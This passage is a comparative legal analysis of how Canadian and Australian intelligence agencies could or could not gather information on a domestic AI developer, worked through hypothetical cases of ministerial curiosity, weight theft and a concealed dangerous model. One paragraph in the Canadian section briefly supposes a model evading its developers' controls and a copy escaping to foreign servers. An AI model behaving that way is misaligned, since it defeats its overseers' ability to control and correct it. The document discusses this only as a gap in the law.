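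This protection depends on where a company is incorporated, regardless of who owns it. Cohere has the same protection as Alderbrook despite its foreign shareholders, and so would a Canadian-incorporated subsidiary of an American developer. But section 16 does not exempt every employee. A foreign researcher in Cohere's Toronto office who has only a work permit is not exempt, because they are neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Much of such a researcher's work is on the company's models. If ministers asked about the researcher in order to learn about the models, CSIS would in reality be directing its collection at the company, which the Act forbids, but an outsider would find this difficult to prove. Alderbrook avoids the problem because all its employees are citizens.

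Section 16 originally allowed collection only "within Canada", which became a problem once people kept their email on servers in other countries. In 2024, Parliament added subsection 16(1.1), which allows CSIS to collect information stored abroad if it does so from within Canada and its target is either in Canada or a person temporarily outside the country. If a foreign official in Ottawa keeps files on an Irish server, for example, the server's location no longer prevents CSIS from reading them. The amendment did not change the exemption for Canadians. Alderbrook would remain exempt even if it kept a backup of its weights in Ireland, because the exemption applies to the company wherever its files are stored.

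### Warrants and the orders of 2024

CSIS can read public material, interview people and recruit sources without a judge's approval if it is acting under section 12 or 16. To intercept messages or search a place covertly, it needs a warrant from a designated judge of the Federal Court. The Minister of Public Safety must first approve the application. The judge then hears it in private, with only the government's side present, and must be satisfied that CSIS has reasonable grounds to believe it needs the warrant to investigate a threat or carry out a section 16 request. CSIS must normally also show *investigative necessity*, which means that less intrusive methods have failed or are unlikely to work.

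Parliament added lighter procedures in June 2024 through Bill C-70, a law against foreign interference. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the CSIS Act* explains that CSIS's limited range of court orders had delayed some investigations and halted others. A preservation order now requires someone to keep information they might otherwise delete, and a production order requires them to hand it over. A single-use warrant covers one act of collection, such as examining a USB key or the phone of someone changing planes at a Canadian airport. The Federal Court must approve all three.

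In July 2026 the Federal Court explained how it would apply the production power. According to *Federal Court sets framework for CSIS production orders under new power* (Singh, 2026), CSIS must meet the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" but need not show investigative necessity. CSIS can therefore ask for a company's records early in a case. Whoever receives the order can ask a judge to cancel or change it, for instance because compliance would be unreasonable.

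A production order must still serve a purpose under section 12 or 16, which limits its use against a developer. If a foreign diplomat used Alderbrook's chatbot to plan a campaign of intimidation against exiles in Canada, a judge could order Alderbrook to produce the diplomat's conversations. The order would be addressed to a Canadian company, but CSIS would be investigating the diplomat. If CSIS asked instead for the test results of Alderbrook's next model, it would have to explain which threat or foreigner they concerned.

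CSIS may also ask for records without an order. The Act confirms that people may hand them over if no law prohibits it and CSIS may collect them under section 12 or 16. According to the Government of Canada's text, nobody can bring civil or criminal proceedings against a person who does so voluntarily. This protection could matter to an engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, although it is arguable whether a promise in a contract counts as a legal prohibition. CSIS must still have a lawful reason to collect the records.

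### Datasets

Besides its section 16 power, CSIS can collect *datasets* of information that does not directly concern a threat, under rules that Parliament passed in 2019 and revised in Bill C-70. The rules responded to a 2016 judgment in which the Federal Court held that CSIS had unlawfully kept data about people who posed no threat, after collecting it while investigating others.

A dataset is an electronic collection of information on a common subject that contains personal information. It must be relevant to CSIS's duties and be something CSIS could not collect or keep under its ordinary powers. One example is a list of people who have lived in a certain country, which officers might search to find a connection they would otherwise miss.

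The rules are strictest for Canadian datasets, which mainly concern Canadians or people in Canada. The Minister of Public Safety determines which classes of these datasets CSIS may collect, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge independent of the government, must approve the classes. Since 2024, a determination has lasted up to two years instead of one, and CSIS has had 180 days instead of 90 to evaluate what it collects. To keep a Canadian dataset after that, CSIS needs the Federal Court's permission. The court must find that the dataset is likely to assist CSIS in its duties, according to the Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024).

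Some of an AI developer's collections, such as a staff directory or the account records of its chatbot's users, appear to qualify as datasets. Benchmark scores, training schedules and model weights usually contain no personal information, so they do not qualify. CSIS therefore cannot use the dataset rules to collect them and has to rely on its ordinary powers, whereas in Germany the absence of personal data might allow material to escape the Control Council's supervision. Even the staff directory would have to fall within an approved class and be relevant to one of CSIS's duties, which do not include following a Canadian company's technical progress.

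### CSE's ban and its exceptions

CSE fits the popular picture of an agency that could secretly read a laboratory's files much better than CSIS does. The *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) allows it to covertly acquire information from the global information infrastructure, which includes networks, computers and the data on them. The purpose must be to provide *foreign intelligence*, meaning information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of a foreign individual, state, organisation or terrorist group. CSE also protects important computer systems, carries out cyber operations and helps other Canadian agencies.

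Section 22 forbids CSE from directing its foreign intelligence, cybersecurity and cyber operations at "a Canadian or at any person in Canada". The Act defines "Canadian" to include companies that were incorporated in Canada or have moved their legal home there. Section 22 protects more people than section 16 of the CSIS Act does. A foreign researcher on a work permit is a person in Canada, so CSE may not target that researcher, though CSIS might be able to.

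Section 23 permits several activities that the ban might otherwise prevent.

| What CSE may do | What it could learn about Alderbrook | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use publicly available information | Published research, job advertisements and anything on sale to the public | Not if a Canadian or a person in Canada reasonably expects the information to stay private |
| Test products, software and systems | What a model on the market can do, and its weaknesses | The test must serve CSE's mandate |
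| Analyse information to advise ministers on a foreign investment | What a foreign buyer might gain | Only for a national security review of the investment |
| Analyse information to advise on supply chains | Whether the company's services are trustworthy | Part of CSE's cybersecurity work |
| Acquire information incidentally | Messages and files found while watching a foreigner | CSE must not have deliberately sought them |

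The permission to test products matters most for AI. CSE could buy access to Alderbrook's public model and measure how well it finds flaws in software, and the government would learn something useful about the company. The text does not limit tests to products already on sale, so CSE could also test an unreleased model that Alderbrook lent it. But nothing in section 23 authorises CSE to break into the company's systems, which it would have to do to take the model secretly. The connection to CSE's mandate also affects which tests it may run. Testing the model's hacking ability fits an agency responsible for cybersecurity far better than testing how much of the company's research the model could do.

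When CSE's own intelligence or cybersecurity work may break Canadian law or intrude on the privacy of people in Canada, the Minister of National Defence must authorise it and the Intelligence Commissioner must approve the authorisation. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026), the commissioner, Simon Noël, issued 14 decisions on CSE and CSIS in 2025, fully approving 13 authorisations and partly approving the other. France's CNCTR handles tens of thousands of requests a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one Canadian authorisation can cover a whole category of activity. The commissioner's approval is binding, whereas the CNCTR gives an opinion. Noël publishes the decisions with redactions, so outsiders can follow at least some of the reasoning.

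CSE may keep incidentally acquired information about Canadians only if it is essential. For foreign intelligence, Noël has accepted a definition under which information is essential if CSE needs it to understand the intelligence or cannot provide the intelligence without it. If CSE intercepted a foreign minister's email about Alderbrook, it might have to keep the company's name for the message to make sense. CSE would find it much harder to justify keeping a long technical attachment.

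### The Canadian's device

One case shows how strictly the ban can apply. CSIS held a warrant against a Canadian and sent CSE information about the contents of the person's device. CSE analysed the information for foreign intelligence. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that reviews the services' work afterwards, concluded that CSE had broken the law.

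CSE defended the analysis as incidental collection. Its argument was plausible because CSIS had obtained the material lawfully and CSE was looking for information about foreigners. NSIRA considered both points irrelevant. "As this device belonged to a Canadian, CSE's actions were directed at a Canadian," it wrote, according to The Canadian Press' *Cyberspy agency breached law by directing actions at Canadian* (2026). CSE had chosen to examine a Canadian's information, so it could not call what it found incidental.

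NSIRA published a summary in November 2024, but the redacted full report became public only in January 2026, after an access-to-information request. NSIRA recommended that CSE's policies prohibit analysing information about Canadians, or people in Canada, to identify foreign intelligence. CSE agreed. NSIRA also wanted CSIS to stop using a particular kind of message to ask CSE for action or further information about Canadians. CSIS refused because it relies on CSE's expertise and thought a complete stop would harm its investigations.

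The case concerned an individual, but the Act's definition of "Canadian" also covers companies, so the same reasoning should apply to a developer. Suppose CSIS copies one of Alderbrook's servers under a warrant while investigating a spy, and passes the copy to CSE. If CSE searches it for information about the spy's government to use in its own foreign intelligence reports, it is directing an activity at Alderbrook, even though the company is innocent and the subject of the search is foreign. The finding also makes reverse targeting harder to disguise, because CSE cannot justify directing an activity at a Canadian by citing a foreign purpose.

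This is a review body's interpretation, and a court could disagree. Even under this interpretation, CSE may give technical help to CSIS, and section 25 then gives it the same authority and limits as CSIS, including the terms of any warrant. CSE's specialists could therefore examine the server for CSIS's spy investigation, but they could not use it as a source for their own reporting. Maintaining this distinction requires good records of whose authority the specialists are using, and those records have not always been in order. NSIRA found that CSE did not routinely share its operational plans with CSIS before working under CSIS's authority, and CSE agreed to do so in its *Responses to finding and recommendations*.

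It is less clear how the finding applies to company data that CSE finds abroad. If CSE breaks into a foreign intelligence service's server and discovers Alderbrook's stolen weights, it has acquired them incidentally. It might then want to run the model to learn what the foreign service can now do with it. That is an ordinary foreign intelligence question, because it concerns a foreign state's capabilities. But the test would also be a deliberate analysis of information relating to a Canadian company, which CSE agreed to prohibit. Neither the statute nor NSIRA's finding settles the point, but the better view is probably that CSE may do what is necessary to identify the files and understand the theft, and may not carry out a full study of the model.

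### The Lawful Access Act, 2026

Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would make it easier for the police and CSIS to use their powers over electronic services. The government introduced it in March 2026, and the House of Commons passed it in June. The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions. Geist (2026), a law professor who has criticised the bill throughout, notes in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the bill now returns to the House. It was not yet law in early December.

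Part 1 would let CSIS demand that a telecommunications provider say whether it serves a particular person or account. CSIS would not need a judge's approval, although the provider could ask a judge to cancel the demand. The rule would not cover a company that only offers a chatbot over the internet, because it applies to telecommunications companies as defined in the Telecommunications Act.

Part 2 would apply to AI services. In the March text, reproduced in MyParliament's *Bill C-22* (2026), an *electronic service* is any service that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information in electronic form. The provider only has to serve people in Canada or do some of its business there. The law firm Fasken's *The Government of Canada introduces Bill C-22* (2026) describes the definition as broad. A chatbot easily fits it because it creates and processes text for its users,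 and paid access to a model for other companies' software does too. A laboratory that trained models only for its own use would probably fall outside the definition because it would provide no service.

Alderbrook would have few duties just for meeting the definition. The main duties apply to *core providers* and to companies that receive an individual order from the Minister of Public Safety. The cabinet can set the classes of core providers, and the Intelligence Commissioner must approve any individual order. The government could require Alderbrook to build and maintain the ability to extract information when someone with legal authority asks for it. It could also require the company to retain metadata about its chatbot's users, but not the content of their conversations.

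The House committee shortened the maximum retention period from a year to six months. It also made clear that the regulations could not create a new power to access customers' personal information, according to the House of Commons SECU Committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026). Under another amendment, a company would have to decrypt a customer's information only if it had supplied the encryption and had the means to undo it. Many chatbot companies can read their users' conversations, so they would gain little from this limit.

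The Senate mostly debated how far these duties should go. A senator's attempt to bar the government from compelling decryption failed by 49 votes to 13. But *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee had added a requirement that every duty imposed by regulation or order be necessary and proportionate. The government opposed that change, and the House may remove it. Senators left broad metadata retention in place. A senior RCMP officer told them that metadata passes through every electronic service, and that it becomes "problematic" when a provider says collecting it does not suit its business. On that view, an AI company that deliberately keeps few records could have to start keeping more.

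All these duties concern what customers do with a service. They would give CSIS no right to see Alderbrook's training runs or unreleased models, and CSIS would still need a warrant or production order to obtain protected customer records. The bill would, however, let inspectors designated by the minister enter business premises without a warrant and copy documents or data to check compliance. They could examine the system that stores the chatbot's metadata, but an inspector who copied test results for the next model would have trouble justifying that as a compliance check.

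### Request 1: the prime minister wants to know

CSIS would have to refuse to investigate Alderbrook's progress. Section 12 does not apply because nobody suspects the company of any threat defined in section 2. Section 16 does not require suspicion, but it bars CSIS from targeting Canadian corporations such as Alderbrook, even if both ministers request it in writing. The Federal Court could not authorise a warrant or a production order unless it served a purpose under one of these sections.

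CSE would have to refuse as well. Alderbrook's models are not foreign intelligence, since no foreign person or state is involved, and section 22 would bar CSE from directing its work at the company even if there were a foreign connection. CSE could not get around this by offering to assist CSIS, because it would then have only CSIS's authority, and CSIS has none here. OCSEC, the watchdog that preceded NSIRA, also took the view in its *Highlights of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2015–2016* that CSE could not ask a partner to target a Canadian on its behalf.

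A government lawyer would have weaker grounds for monitoring Alderbrook in Canada than in France. The French economic purpose might, on a generous reading, cover monitoring a company because it is important. In Canada, greater importance to defence or foreign policy would bring Alderbrook closer to the subject matter of section 16, but the exclusion of Canadian corporations would still apply. The lawyer would have to argue that rapid progress in AI is itself a threat to the security of Canada. That argument does not fit the definition in section 2, which covers only spying, interference, violence and subversion.

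CSIS could not recruit an Alderbrook engineer as a secret source for this purpose either. Recruiting a source needs no warrant, but the information the engineer provided would still have to concern a threat or a foreigner. In France, recruiting a source was the easiest way for a service to learn about a developer without involving the approval body. The Canadian government can learn only what the company publishes or agrees to tell it, and what CSE finds by testing products it can lawfully obtain. It could, however, ask CSE to collect the same information about a Chinese developer abroad.

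### Request 2: the developer as a witness

Foreign theft of Alderbrook's weights is espionage that harms Canada's interests, so CSIS may investigate it under limb (a). The targets are the foreign officers and the employee who helps them. As the victim, Alderbrook has little reason to fear a charge, but it holds much of the evidence. CSIS would want its access logs, building records and probably copies of the affected machines.

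Alderbrook could hand over these records voluntarily, and a company that has lost its most valuable files would normally be glad to. If it refused, perhaps to hide how poor its security had been, CSIS could apply for a production order. If CSIS feared that somebody would delete the logs, it could ask for a preservation order first. The court would still want to know how the requested records related to the theft. A demand for every document about the next model would be hard to justify if the thief had taken an older one.

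A warrant could collect more than an order for particular records, because a copy of the employee's laptop would include whatever they were working on. CSIS may keep information about the theft if that is strictly necessary, but under the 2016 judgment it cannot treat a lawful warrant as permission to keep everything about the people around a target. The dataset rules allow some exceptions for collections with personal information, but they offer little help with a folder of test results.

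The investigation would nevertheless give ministers some idea of Alderbrook's progress. CSIS reports to the government on threats, and it cannot explain how serious a theft is without describing what was stolen. If the stolen model can hack power stations, CSIS should report that. Ministers would then know what one unreleased model could do at the time of the theft. They could not ask CSIS to update the assessment every few months after the case had closed, because those reports would be about the company rather than the theft.

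CSE could pursue the foreign officers' communications abroad under its own mandate, and help CSIS inside Canada under CSIS's warrants. With ministerial authorisation, it could also try to delete the stolen weights from a foreign server as an active cyber operation. The Act forbids it to direct such an operation at infrastructure in Canada. The Intelligence Commissioner's approval covers CSE's foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work but not its cyber operations, whereas in Germany the Control Council must approve some of the BND's active operations.

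CSE could monitor Alderbrook's own network for further attacks only if the Minister of National Defence designated the network as important to the government. The company would have to request this in writing, and the Intelligence Commissioner would have to approve the authorisation. Noël approved five authorisations for systems outside the federal government in 2025. CSE could keep information it collected about Canadians this way only if it needed that information to identify, isolate, prevent or reduce harm to the system. A developer could therefore ask CSE to watch for intruders without permitting it to study the research on the same machines.

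### Request 3: a dangerous model and no hostile aim

CSIS would probably have to decline to investigate the hidden model, even though the danger could be greater than in many cases it accepts. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon threatens lives, but limb (c) requires activities directed toward or in support of violence for a political, religious or ideological objective. Alderbrook's managers have no such objective. Their secrecy is deceptive, but limb (b) covers deception only in foreign-influenced activities. French services could argue that an investigation would serve their purpose of preventing weapons proliferation, an argument that CSIS does not have.

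The case would change if the employee also reported that a customer with extremist views had been trying to get access to the model. CSIS could investigate the customer under limb (c), and to judge the threat it might need to know what the model could do. A judge could order Alderbrook to produce records of the customer's contacts with the company, and perhaps the safety tests that showed what help the model would give. The company would again be a source of evidence about somebody else. The mere possibility that such a customer might appear is too general to count as suspected activity.

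If the model had begun to evade its developers' controls, the definition would fit even less well. Nobody would be spying or planning violence, and Parliament's list covers the conduct of people and states, not software. If a copy escaped to rented servers abroad, CSE would face a further difficulty, because foreign intelligence must concern a foreign individual, state, organisation or terrorist group. CSE could investigate a foreign group running the copy. If no one was running it, CSE would have to rely on its cybersecurity mandate, under which it could help defend government systems or designated networks once the model threatened them. The BND's task is wider here because it covers knowledge about foreign countries more generally.

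CSIS could pass the employee's warning to the police under a 2024 power to disclose information to those who investigate breaches of Canadian law. But Canadian police generally need grounds to suspect or believe that an offence has been committed before a judge will let them demand records or search a company, and hiding a dangerous model may not be an offence. German police have a clearer duty to avert dangers, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. In Canada, CSIS, CSE and the police could all take the warning seriously and still have no power to examine the model without the company's consent.

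## Australia: protection for citizens and a boundary drawn at the coast

Canadian law bars foreign intelligence collection against Alderbrook because it is a Canadian company. Australian law also protects companies for being Australian, but the protection depends more on their location. Australia's foreign intelligence services mainly collect information about people and organisations abroad, and its domestic security service is limited to a fixed list of threats. An AI developer that operates only in Australia and poses none of those threats falls outside both remits. However, its staff have less protection when they travel abroad. Ministers, not judges, approve intrusive methods.

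### Two statutes and four agencies

ASIO, the domestic security service, operates under the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1979). Section 17 tasks it with obtaining and evaluating intelligence "relevant to security". The Act defines security as protection from espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence, violence between communities, attacks on the defence system and foreign interference. The definition also covers protecting the country's borders from serious threats and carrying out Australia's responsibilities to other countries on these matters. It does not mention the economy, science or technology.

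ASIO also collects *foreign intelligence* inside Australia, meaning intelligence about the capabilities, intentions or activities of people or organisations outside the country. A visiting foreign official's laptop may hold such intelligence even if the official poses no threat. Under section 27A, ASIO can get a warrant to search, bug or hack for it. Section 27B covers methods that need no warrant, such as talking to people who know something useful.

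The *Intelligence Services Act 2001* governs ASIS, ASD and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation (AGO), which makes maps and analyses satellite images.

| Agency and task | What it may collect | Who approves intrusive methods |
|---|---|---|
| ASIO, security | Intelligence relevant to a listed threat | The Attorney-General |
| ASIO, foreign intelligence inside Australia | Intelligence about people and organisations outside Australia | The Attorney-General, on advice from the defence or foreign minister |
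| ASIS, human sources | Intelligence about people and organisations outside Australia | The foreign minister, if the target is Australian |
| ASD, signals | Intelligence about people and organisations outside Australia | The defence minister, if the target is Australian |
| AGO, imagery | The same, plus images that support the armed forces or national security work at home | The defence minister, if the target is Australian |

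The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official, inspects the agencies' files and receives copies of many ministerial decisions, mostly after the event. Australia has no equivalent of the German council or the Canadian judge, whose approval a service needs before it acts.

### When a company counts as an Australian

The 2001 Act gives extra protection to an *Australian person*, defined as a citizen or a permanent resident. The Act's definition of "permanent resident" includes a company incorporated under a law in force in a State or Territory, unless foreigners control it. Australian companies normally register under the national Corporations Act, which is in force in every State, so Alderbrook qualifies. The definition had the same wording in the May 2013 text on the Federal Register of Legislation.

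The ASIO Act also counts companies as permanent residents, but it has a narrower exception for foreign control.

| Company | Protected under the ASIO Act's foreign intelligence rules? | An "Australian person" for ASIS, ASD and AGO? |
|---|---|---|
| Alderbrook, with Australian owners | Yes | Yes |
| An Australian company that one foreign citizen living abroad controls | Yes | No |
| An Australian company that a foreign government controls | No | No |
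| A company incorporated abroad, with an office in Sydney | No | No |

The 2001 Act removes a company's protection if a foreigner is in a position to control it, even if that person never interferes. It also removes protection if a group controls the company and none of its members is an Australian citizen or permanent resident. A single Australian in the group could therefore make a difference, for example if two American founders and one Australian founder ran the company.

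### The limit at the coast

Alderbrook's strongest protection from ASIS and ASD is the limit that section 11 of the 2001 Act places on their purposes. The agencies may work only in the interests of national security, foreign relations or national economic well-being, and only so far as people or organisations outside Australia affect these matters. The second condition makes the economic purpose narrower than the otherwise similar French one. ASIS may find out what a Californian developer is about to release because that could affect Australia's economy. The same purpose does not cover Alderbrook's next model, even though it might affect the economy even more, because Alderbrook is in Australia.

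The limit also closes the gap that Canadian law leaves for foreign researchers on work permits. A researcher on a temporary visa in Sydney is not a permanent resident, so ASIO could seek a foreign intelligence warrant that named her. But the warrant would have to be for intelligence about people or organisations abroad, so it could cover her contact with a foreign ministry but not her work on an Australian company's model.

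The same geographical test works against Australians who travel. If Alderbrook's chief scientist attends a conference in Singapore, she falls within the literal terms of ASIS's function of collecting intelligence about people outside Australia. Her protection then depends on the rules about Australian persons.

Section 11 does not apply to ASD's cybersecurity advice, its technical help to other Australian authorities, or most of AGO's work other than foreign intelligence. These exemptions allow the two agencies to deal with a domestic company, but none gives them a general power to investigate one.

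### When a minister may authorise spying on an Australian

ASIS, ASD and AGO need a minister's authorisation before they use covert and intrusive methods to produce intelligence on an Australian person. The minister must be satisfied that the work is necessary for one of the agency's functions and that its consequences will be reasonable. The person must also be involved, or likely to be involved, in at least one of nine kinds of activity. These include acting for a foreign power, threatening security, spreading weapons of mass destruction and putting anyone's safety at significant risk. Some serious crimes also count, including crimes that involve using or transferring intellectual property. An authorisation lasts up to six months. If it is based on a threat to security, the Attorney-General must also agree.

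Technical progress is not on the list, so even if Alderbrook's chief scientist were in Singapore, the foreign minister could not authorise ASIS to break into her laptop to learn how good the next model is.

The rule also makes reverse targeting harder, because it applies even if producing intelligence on an Australian is only one of several purposes. If ASD intercepted a Japanese customer's communications partly to read Alderbrook's replies, it would also need an authorisation concerning Alderbrook.

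The requirement covered more methods until April 2022. According to the explanatory memorandum to the Parliament of Australia's *National Security Legislation Amendment (Comprehensive Review and Other Measures No. 1) Bill* (2021), the bill limited it to covert and intrusive methods, including any for which ASIO would need a warrant in Australia. An ASIS officer may now listen to the chief scientist's conference talk and question her over dinner without an authorisation. It is less clear whether the officer would need one to pose as an investor. ASIO could do that in Australia without a warrant, but the definition also covers methods that don't need a warrant if they are covert and intrusive, and a long deception aimed at a company's secrets is arguably both.

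If an agency collects information about an Australian incidentally, privacy rules determine what it may keep and pass on. The responsible minister writes these rules after consulting the Inspector-General and the Attorney-General, and must publish them except for sensitive parts. The rules cover "Australian persons", which can include companies, so they protect Alderbrook's secrets as well as its employees', unlike the German safeguards that apply only to personal data.

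### The change of 2021

Until December 2021, ASIO could not request a foreign intelligence warrant to collect information about a citizen or permanent resident. The *Foreign Intelligence Legislation Amendment Act 2021* allows ASIO to request such a warrant if its Director-General reasonably suspects that the person is acting for a foreign power. The request must explain the grounds for the suspicion.

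The government wanted to remove a difference between the rules for collecting intelligence on Australians at home and abroad. If an Australian worked for a foreign government in Jakarta, ASIS could get authorisation to spy on him, but ASIO could not get a foreign intelligence warrant against him once he flew home to Perth. Dennis Richardson, a former head of ASIO, had recommended closing this gap in his review of intelligence law, and Parliament's intelligence committee gave the same reason in *Committee recommends foreign intelligence legislation amendments*. Elphick (2021), writing for the Parliamentary Library, reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a citizen who is an agent of a foreign state.

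This reason is sensible, but the gap was smaller than it sounds. ASIO could already investigate a secret agent under its security function, which covers espionage and foreign interference. The change matters most for Australians who know what a foreign government intends and whose work for it is open or harmless to Australia.

Parliament hardly debated the change. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Foreign Intelligence Legislation Amendment Bill 2021* (2021), the government introduced the bill on 25 August and both houses had passed it by the following day. The intelligence committee had examined it in private and raised no dissent. Elphick found no public explanation for the urgency. The technical problems were several years old, and the government had responded to Richardson's review eight months earlier. The committee has been able to review how the law operates since September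 2026.

The exception also applies to companies, because the ASIO Act counts them as permanent residents. An AI developer could fall under it by working for a foreign government. Selling a ministry ordinary access to a chatbot should not be enough, because a seller normally acts on its own behalf. The exception would be much more likely to cover a developer that ran a foreign government's surveillance system under that government's instructions. Even then, the warrant would have to seek intelligence about the foreign government, so it could not authorise a general study of the developer's research.

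The 2021 Act also changed the rules on intercepting communications that cross the border. The old law prohibited ASIO from intercepting a purely domestic message under a foreign communications warrant, even by accident, though on modern networks it is often hard to tell where the sender and recipient are. ASIO may now intercept messages before it knows whether they are domestic. It must then screen out the domestic ones and destroy them unless they appear to concern a significant risk to someone's life, in which case it must tell the Inspector-General. ASIO would normally have to destroy an email between two Alderbrook engineers about their next training run, but it could keep one about a model that designs pathogens.

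### Witnesses who must answer

With a questioning warrant from the Attorney-General, ASIO can also compel people to answer questions and hand over records, even if they are not suspected of anything. This could give it far more information about an AI laboratory than interception would. Refusing is punishable by up to five years in prison, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026), a critical account on a law firm's website. ASIO can question adults for up to 24 hours, in eight-hour blocks. They may contact a lawyer but must keep the session secret.

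Parliament extended this power on 20 August 2026. It had covered espionage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence, and for adults it now also covers the other listed threats to security. The powers expire three years after the new law begins. In June the government had dropped its plan to make them permanent, though The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026) calls them permanent in its headline.

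The extension does not let ASIO question people about AI progress, because all the permitted subjects are still threats to security. But if ASIO is investigating a spy at Alderbrook, it could make an innocent engineer explain what the spy had copied and what the files can do. A Canadian production order can obtain the engineer's records but cannot make her answer questions.

### Critical infrastructure and technical assistance

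Australia also has a law for emergencies at companies that provide essential services, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. It lets the home affairs minister authorise three kinds of intervention when an incident seriously threatens the economy, society, defence or national security and no other regulatory system offers an effective response. The government can order a company to supply information, order it to take a particular action or, in a cyber incident, ask ASD to intervene. ASD may then enter the company's systems, analyse them and copy data. ASD's intervention also requires the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, and the company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. In 2024 Parliament extended the first two powers to serious incidents other than cyberattacks.

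The Act covers particular assets in sectors that include data storage and processing, and does not name AI developers as a class. A data centre counts as critical if its operator uses it mainly to provide commercial storage or processing to governments, or to handle important data for other critical infrastructure. A cluster that Alderbrook uses only to train its own models does not fit this description, however powerful it is. If Alderbrook rented space in a commercial data centre that served government departments, the data centre might be covered, but not because of Alderbrook's research.

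A developer could become subject to the Act through its customers. If Alderbrook used one of its server halls mainly to process data for federal departments, that hall might qualify as a critical asset. A model that provided a critical capability to the armed forces might bring the company under the separate rules for the defence industry. The minister can also declare other assets critical if they belong to a listed sector.

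A company with a critical asset has to report serious cyber incidents, generally within 12 or 72 hours depending on their impact. These can include breaches of confidentiality, so unlike the French duty, this one could cover a theft of model weights. The intervention powers would let ASD see a great deal, but only while it dealt with the incident, and a model's unexpected capability is not in itself an incident, even if ministers want to know about it.

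The 2001 Act makes it easier for a company to ask ASD for help. Since November 2024, it has allowed ASD to pass on certain information about a cyber incident only for permitted cybersecurity purposes. The government hopes that companies will ask for help sooner if their admissions do not go straight to a regulator.

The technical assistance powers, which Parliament added to the Telecommunications Act in 2018, apply to AI developers more directly. They cover companies that provide electronic services to users in Australia or develop software for such services. A company that offers a public chatbot is clearly covered, but a laboratory with no outside users probably is not. ASIO, ASIS and ASD may ask a covered company for voluntary help. ASIO may also order the company to give help it can already give, and the Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval, may order it to build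 a new capability.

The kinds of help include supplying technical information and assisting with tests, so ASIO could learn how Alderbrook's systems work, perhaps in some detail. But an order must relate to ASIO's work safeguarding national security, and it cannot replace a warrant where the law requires one. For example, if ASIO had a warrant for a foreign agent's chatbot account, it could order Alderbrook to help retrieve the conversations, but could not use the same order to obtain the training plan for the next model.

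### Request 1: the prime minister wants to know

ASIS and ASD would have to refuse because Alderbrook is in Australia. For the same reason, ASIO could not treat the request as foreign intelligence. Section 27B does not ban collecting information about Australians, but it covers only foreign intelligence. An ASIO officer could use it to ask an Alderbrook engineer what she had learned at her previous job in California, but not what she is building now.

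ASIO's security function is harder to dismiss as a basis for collecting intelligence on AI developers. Unlike CSIS, ASIO does not need to suspect a threat before it collects intelligence. The intelligence only has to be relevant to security, which includes protection from espionage. A government lawyer could argue that ASIO cannot protect the country's most valuable technology without knowing who has it. This argument would justify asking which companies train frontier models, roughly how capable the models are and how well the companies guard them. ASIO does not need a warrant to ask these questions or to recruit a source.

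This argument supports only part of what the prime minister wants. ASIO may need to know that Alderbrook has a model worth stealing, but knowing what proportion of the research there is done by AI would do little to help it protect the weights. A regular secret report on the company's progress would amount to economic intelligence. A warrant to search Alderbrook's computers would also be hard to justify when nobody has found a spy, because the Attorney-General would have to believe that access would substantially assist ASIO on a matter important to security.

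The decision would rest with a few people inside the government. Under section 8 of the ASIO Act, the minister can override the Director-General's view on whether security justifies collecting intelligence about a particular individual only by a written direction with reasons. The minister must send copies to the Inspector-General and the prime minister. Since the prime minister is making the request here, the Inspector-General's copy is the more useful safeguard. The minister could not use a direction to add technical progress to the definition of security, but could use one to impose a doubtful claim of relevance on a reluctant Director-General.

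AGO could lawfully provide a small part of the answer. It may supply images and maps to other federal authorities, and may collect images to support their national security functions. If the energy department were planning the electricity grid, AGO could give it pictures of Alderbrook's data centre showing new halls, cooling equipment and power lines. An analyst could use them to estimate the company's total computing power. AGO would need an authorisation to study the company by covert and intrusive methods.

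ASD may help federal authorities with computer technologies. If Alderbrook lent an unreleased model to the Australian AI Safety Institute, ASD's specialists could help test the model's hacking ability. They would need the company's consent, because the 2001 Act does not excuse ASD from liability for acts on computers in Australia that ASIO would need a warrant to do.

### Request 2: the spy and the engineer next door

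Foreign theft of Alderbrook's weights is espionage, so ASIO may investigate. An *identified person warrant* would suit an investigation of the suspected employee. The Attorney-General issues the warrant if ASIO's Director-General reasonably suspects the employee of activities that harm security, and if the warrant is likely to help substantially. The warrant gives only conditional approval for the methods it lists, and the Attorney-General or the Director-General must then authorise each search, computer intrusion or listening device. Once the Attorney-General has issued the warrant, the Director-General can therefore decide when ASIO searches an office at Alderbrook.

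Such a search could reveal much about the company. Officers look for material relevant to the suspect's activities, but they may copy anything they find that appears relevant to intelligence ASIO may lawfully collect. They could copy a folder about another foreign service's approaches to Alderbrook, but probably not the test scores of a model the suspect never touched, unless ASIO needed them to judge what a spy might want next.

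ASIO can also search the computer of someone it does not suspect, because its ordinary warrants depend on whether access would help with an important security matter. It would normally ask Alderbrook for the logs. If the company refused, ASIO could seek a warrant for Alderbrook's servers, or question the engineer who worked next to the suspect.

If the employee is working for a foreign state, the 2021 exception means ASIO could also use the employee's messages, under a foreign intelligence warrant, to learn what that state plans to do with the model. The Act also allows ASIO to give Alderbrook protective security advice, and to charge a fee for it, if the minister has approved the company, or companies of its kind, as recipients.

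Abroad, ASIS may recruit sources among the thieves, and ASD may intercept their messages and disrupt cybercrime by people outside Australia. If ASD found the weights on their server, it might want to run the model to see what the foreign state could now do. NSIRA's strict reading of the Canadian ban makes the legality of such a test doubtful in Canada, but the Australian rule depends on the purpose of the activity. A test meant only to measure the foreign state's new abilities would be foreign intelligence, so ASD probably would not need an authorisation concerning Alderbrook.

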